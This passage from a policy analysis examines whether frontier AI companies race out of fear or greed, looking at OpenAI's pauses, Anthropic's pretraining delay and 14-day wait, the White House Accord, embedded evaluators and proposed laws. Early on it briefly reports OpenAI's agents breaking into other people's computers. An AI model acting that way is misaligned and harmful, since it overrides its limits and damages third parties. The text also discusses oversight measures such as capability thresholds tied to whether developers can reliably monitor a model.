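OpenAI has put no figure on what it calls the "real competitive cost" of the September pause. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards, which is the problem companies face in a stag hunt.

The pauses are weak evidence of that motive, because OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents. Even a company that cared only about profit would stop a system that was breaking into other people's computers. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman went further on 15 September, saying OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. But the next incident came five days later and gave the company a separate reason to stop, so nobody can tell whether he would have kept the promise without it.

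METR and the research group Redwood Research both published reports on the July attack, but the public has mostly had to take OpenAI's word for how long and how extensive the pauses were.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic is a clearer example, because it says no incident prompted its delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the models already on sale are unaffected. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic has also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and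 paused the general release of new ones.

The company has made some use of the time. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal.

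Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland estimates the delay at two or three days. If he is right, the company gives up much less of its lead, but the world also gains much less safety.

TechTrenches recalls that in June Anthropic had promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. A company afraid of its rivals would make that promise. By November Anthropic was accepting some delay without waiting for anyone else, so that fear can't have been its only consideration.

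### How the 14-day wait works

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If it finished a model every 60 days and always used the newest one allowed, the model used for this research would be 30 days old on average with no wait, 44 days old with the 14-day wait, and 105 days old with a 75-day wait.

Epoch measures progress of 14 points a year on its index, so a 14-day wait leaves the research model about half a point weaker, and a wait of 60 to 90 days leaves it 2.3 to 3.5 points weaker. A weaker model slows work on the next one, and the effect compounds. If progress became four times as fast, a 14-day wait would set the model back more than two points. A fixed wait therefore slows research more as AI speeds up. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod, which stops the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from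 running away.

He wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, which is 46 to 76 days longer than his own company is waiting. Global News attributes the difference to investors and competition. If that is right, the gap roughly measures how much of Anthropic's speed comes from fear of falling behind. It is probably an overestimate, because he can recommend a longer wait without Anthropic having to observe it unless Congress passes the law.

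### Could anyone check, and did the stock listing matter?

TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. The one piece of evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock listing, in which the company told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

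The 14-day rule is harder to check. TechTrenches points out that Amodei doesn't say who will verify the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. An outside evaluator with access to the computing logs could do both.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. They rose about 10%, to $101.10, on the day of Amodei's announcement. TechTrenches infers that investors didn't regard the six-week delay as a cost, but the rise is very weak evidence either way, because investors had already known about the delay for five weeks and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

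Karpf (2026) makes a better argument in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He notes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing, and he doubts that the industry can restrain itself when its moral concerns and its interests conflict. A listing also brings in shareholders who expect growth, which makes future delays harder. But a company that feared its rivals would want the money as much as a greedy one, so we can't tell from the listing whether fear or greed was the motive. The listing does count against the idea that Anthropic puts caution above everything else.

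TechTrenches also complains that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising, though it concedes it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launched something every few weeks that year, so almost any essay would have appeared near a launch.

### What rivals did meanwhile

If fear is mutual, when one company slows down, its rivals should slow down a little too. Gan's model predicts this response when the prize is large, but examples are hard to find in the public record.

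| Company | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training in August and September, and GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra from 3 September, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of some newer ones | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| Google | Early access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
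| Meta | A Muse model, over safety and security concerns | Muse Glimmer on 10 August |
| xAI | Nothing publicly known | Grok 4.6 on 12 August |

The count of Google's models comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for pacing, but its releases didn't slow down.

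Those releases don't prove that Google ignored the call. A frontier model takes months to build, so most of what came out in October and November was already in preparation before anyone paused. The response to Amodei's November measures will take even longer to appear. A clear test would require knowing what each company was training at the time, which companies keep secret.

### Agreements without a speed limit

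In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the automation of AI research. They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

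The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, said he signed because the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the danger and knows that the others know. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt because a company that privately wants to slow down may not realise that its rivals do too.

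The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies believe fear keeps the race going, but weaker evidence of the companies' own positions. Signing required little of the signatories, and those who commented did so in a personal capacity. Zuckerberg, who runs the company Zhao works for, sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court, and doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

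The accord shows that the rivals can all sign the same document when the president invites them. It didn't require any of them to slow down, so it doesn't show whether they would. A company could have signed it whether it was driven by fear, greed or a belief that speed is good.

A real agreement on speed would also risk breaking antitrust law, which usually treats competitors who agree to produce less as a cartel, even if their reasons are good. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. So the companies can't simply make the truce recommended on the basis of models of the race, and their failure to make one doesn't prove that they would rather race.

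### Evaluators inside the companies

The most useful agreement so far is on outside checks. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Within a day, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, in a post that Manton Reece reproduces on his blog. But no rival had announced a matching delay by early December.

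Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of them. But in his response to Amodei's second essay, thezvi says that neither company is giving the full access it promised. An evaluator with full access would see a company's valuable secrets as well as its embarrassing ones.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle when the claim being checked is simple. An evaluator could confirm that pretraining had not started before January, or that a new model was not used for capability research for 14 days, without revealing how the model works. Rivals would then have a reason to believe that the developer had held back.

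Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can report a broken promise but can't penalise anyone for it. Reporting might be enough to reassure a rival that wants to slow down, but it won't stop a company that gains by cheating.

### Amodei's five principles

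A law could provide the penalties. Amodei's second essay lists five principles for such a law. Lifland quotes part of the list, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises it.

- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the danger was unacceptable.
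- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced any further.

He also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause.

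A company that races only out of fear should ask for roughly this law, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals might ask for it too. Suppose we think at first that a company is equally likely to be seeking safety or advantage. If 90% of safety-seekers and 60% of advantage-seekers would call for such a law, hearing a company call for it raises the chance that it seeks safety only from 50% to 60%. If 40% of safety-seekers but only 10% of advantage-seekers would accept a damaging delay alone, seeing a company accept one raises the chance from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a sacrifice is stronger evidence of a company's motives than a proposal. Anthropic, however, may have sacrificed little by its delay.

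In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately taking a draft bill around Congress. As TechTrenches describes it, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its June framework, Anthropic had accepted overriding state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

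After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state laws. Anthropic may have been writing something a Republican Congress might pass, or it may prefer weak rules while asking for strong ones in public. The next bill it supports will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay, especially if that bill includes the wait.

### OpenAI's limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each capability threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits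 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers could reliably monitor the model.

To decide where a model stands, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 every time has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

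This is an objective number, but it mainly reflects pretraining. Later training can teach a model to write software or attack computers without improving its perplexity, so a developer could stop just short of a threshold and add the dangerous skills afterwards. The other tests would have to detect those skills. Scores are also comparable only when everyone measures them on the same text in the same way.

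OpenAI gives fear as its reason for wanting shared rules. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company as saying that such rules would let progress continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI has also made a small concession by publishing its perplexity over time, which gives rivals useful information. But its support for limits has not required it to give up anything so far, because it has not proposed a number, a date or a body to enforce them.

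OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the company's earlier framework, from June, specified how federal law would override state laws far more fully than it specified the thresholds, the measurements or who would do the assessing. The gap is partly excusable because nobody yet knows how to write good thresholds. But if Congress had passed only the finished parts, OpenAI would have got relief from state laws and few new duties.

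### What Congress has done

By early December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead without one. The federal attempts to override state laws over the past year came from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), and none of these is a statute.

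The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, none of which sets a limit on the pace of AI development. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive.

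Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

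Those majorities aren't large enough to impose a speed limit over Trump's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. For that, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

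David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, made a similar charge against Amodei's new essay. He says that when only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply, the incumbents get to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

This argument has some merit. If audits, evaluators and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $65 billion would spend less than 0.1% of it on them, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%.

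The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly called for lighter burdens on the others. The FRONTIER Act's threshold has a similar effect. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Very few start-ups spend that much on one model.

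This addresses most of Le Pogam's complaint, but a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still pay the same fixed costs as Anthropic with much less income. Public funding for the evaluators, or fees that rise with revenue, would reduce the problem.

Unlike the paperwork, the waiting period could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on which models it covers. If it applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, it slows only the leaders and narrows their lead, so a leader trying to protect its position would be foolish to ask for it. If it applies to any model that is much better than the same company's last one, it also slows challengers and helps preserve the current ranking. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could mean either, and the wording of a bill would make it much clearer whom the rule serves.

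Le Pogam also asks who will restrain the officials with the power to block a model. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he still prefers that the government, rather than the companies, make them. Under either approach, an administration could still use the power against a company it dislikes, so courts would need to be able to overturn its decisions quickly.

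### Is pacing too weak?

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they don't provide enough time. He thinks the world needs many years, far more than America's lead over China, so he doesn't expect a domestic slowdown to be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

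He also prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research instead. Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's proposal share the weakness that somebody has to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Inspectors enforcing a cap mainly have to measure how companies use their computers. They would still need to tell research apart from serving customers, but that is easier than proving that a model is safe.

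Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The first reason is weaker if ChinaTalk is right that America could slow down considerably and stay ahead. The third depends on the judgement of Anthropic, the company that would lose most from concluding otherwise.

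The two plans conflict less than the argument suggests. A 60-day wait checked by evaluators would give governments practice at enforcing a limit, and an agency could lengthen the wait. But companies may easily evade it by improving their models in many small steps, none of them "significant". Lifland's estimates of the delay generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

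### Is any slowdown needed?

Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. He is right that a company can hold back an unsafe model without a common rule, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so in 2026.

When companies slow down alone, each decides by its own standard and often with poor information. OpenAI, for example, discovered its training fault late. A company also has good reason to delay a product that would embarrass it, but much less reason to delay one that mostly endangers other people. Zuckerberg's example shows that competition doesn't always prevent caution, so companies do have some choice, but it doesn't show that they will be cautious enough.

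Self-interest could explain his position, just as it could explain Amodei's. A rule that keeps AI companies in their current order hurts those that are behind more than those that are ahead, and Meta has been trying to catch up. If we discount Anthropic's support for rules because it might gain from them, we should also discount opposition from companies that might lose.

On 29 September, the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier he had said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". His main reason is the contest with China. Opponents of regulation also point to its economic cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate rests on the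 group's own assumptions. It also concerns how quickly businesses adopt AI under different state laws, so Congress can't use it to work out the cost of making a handful of developers wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next.
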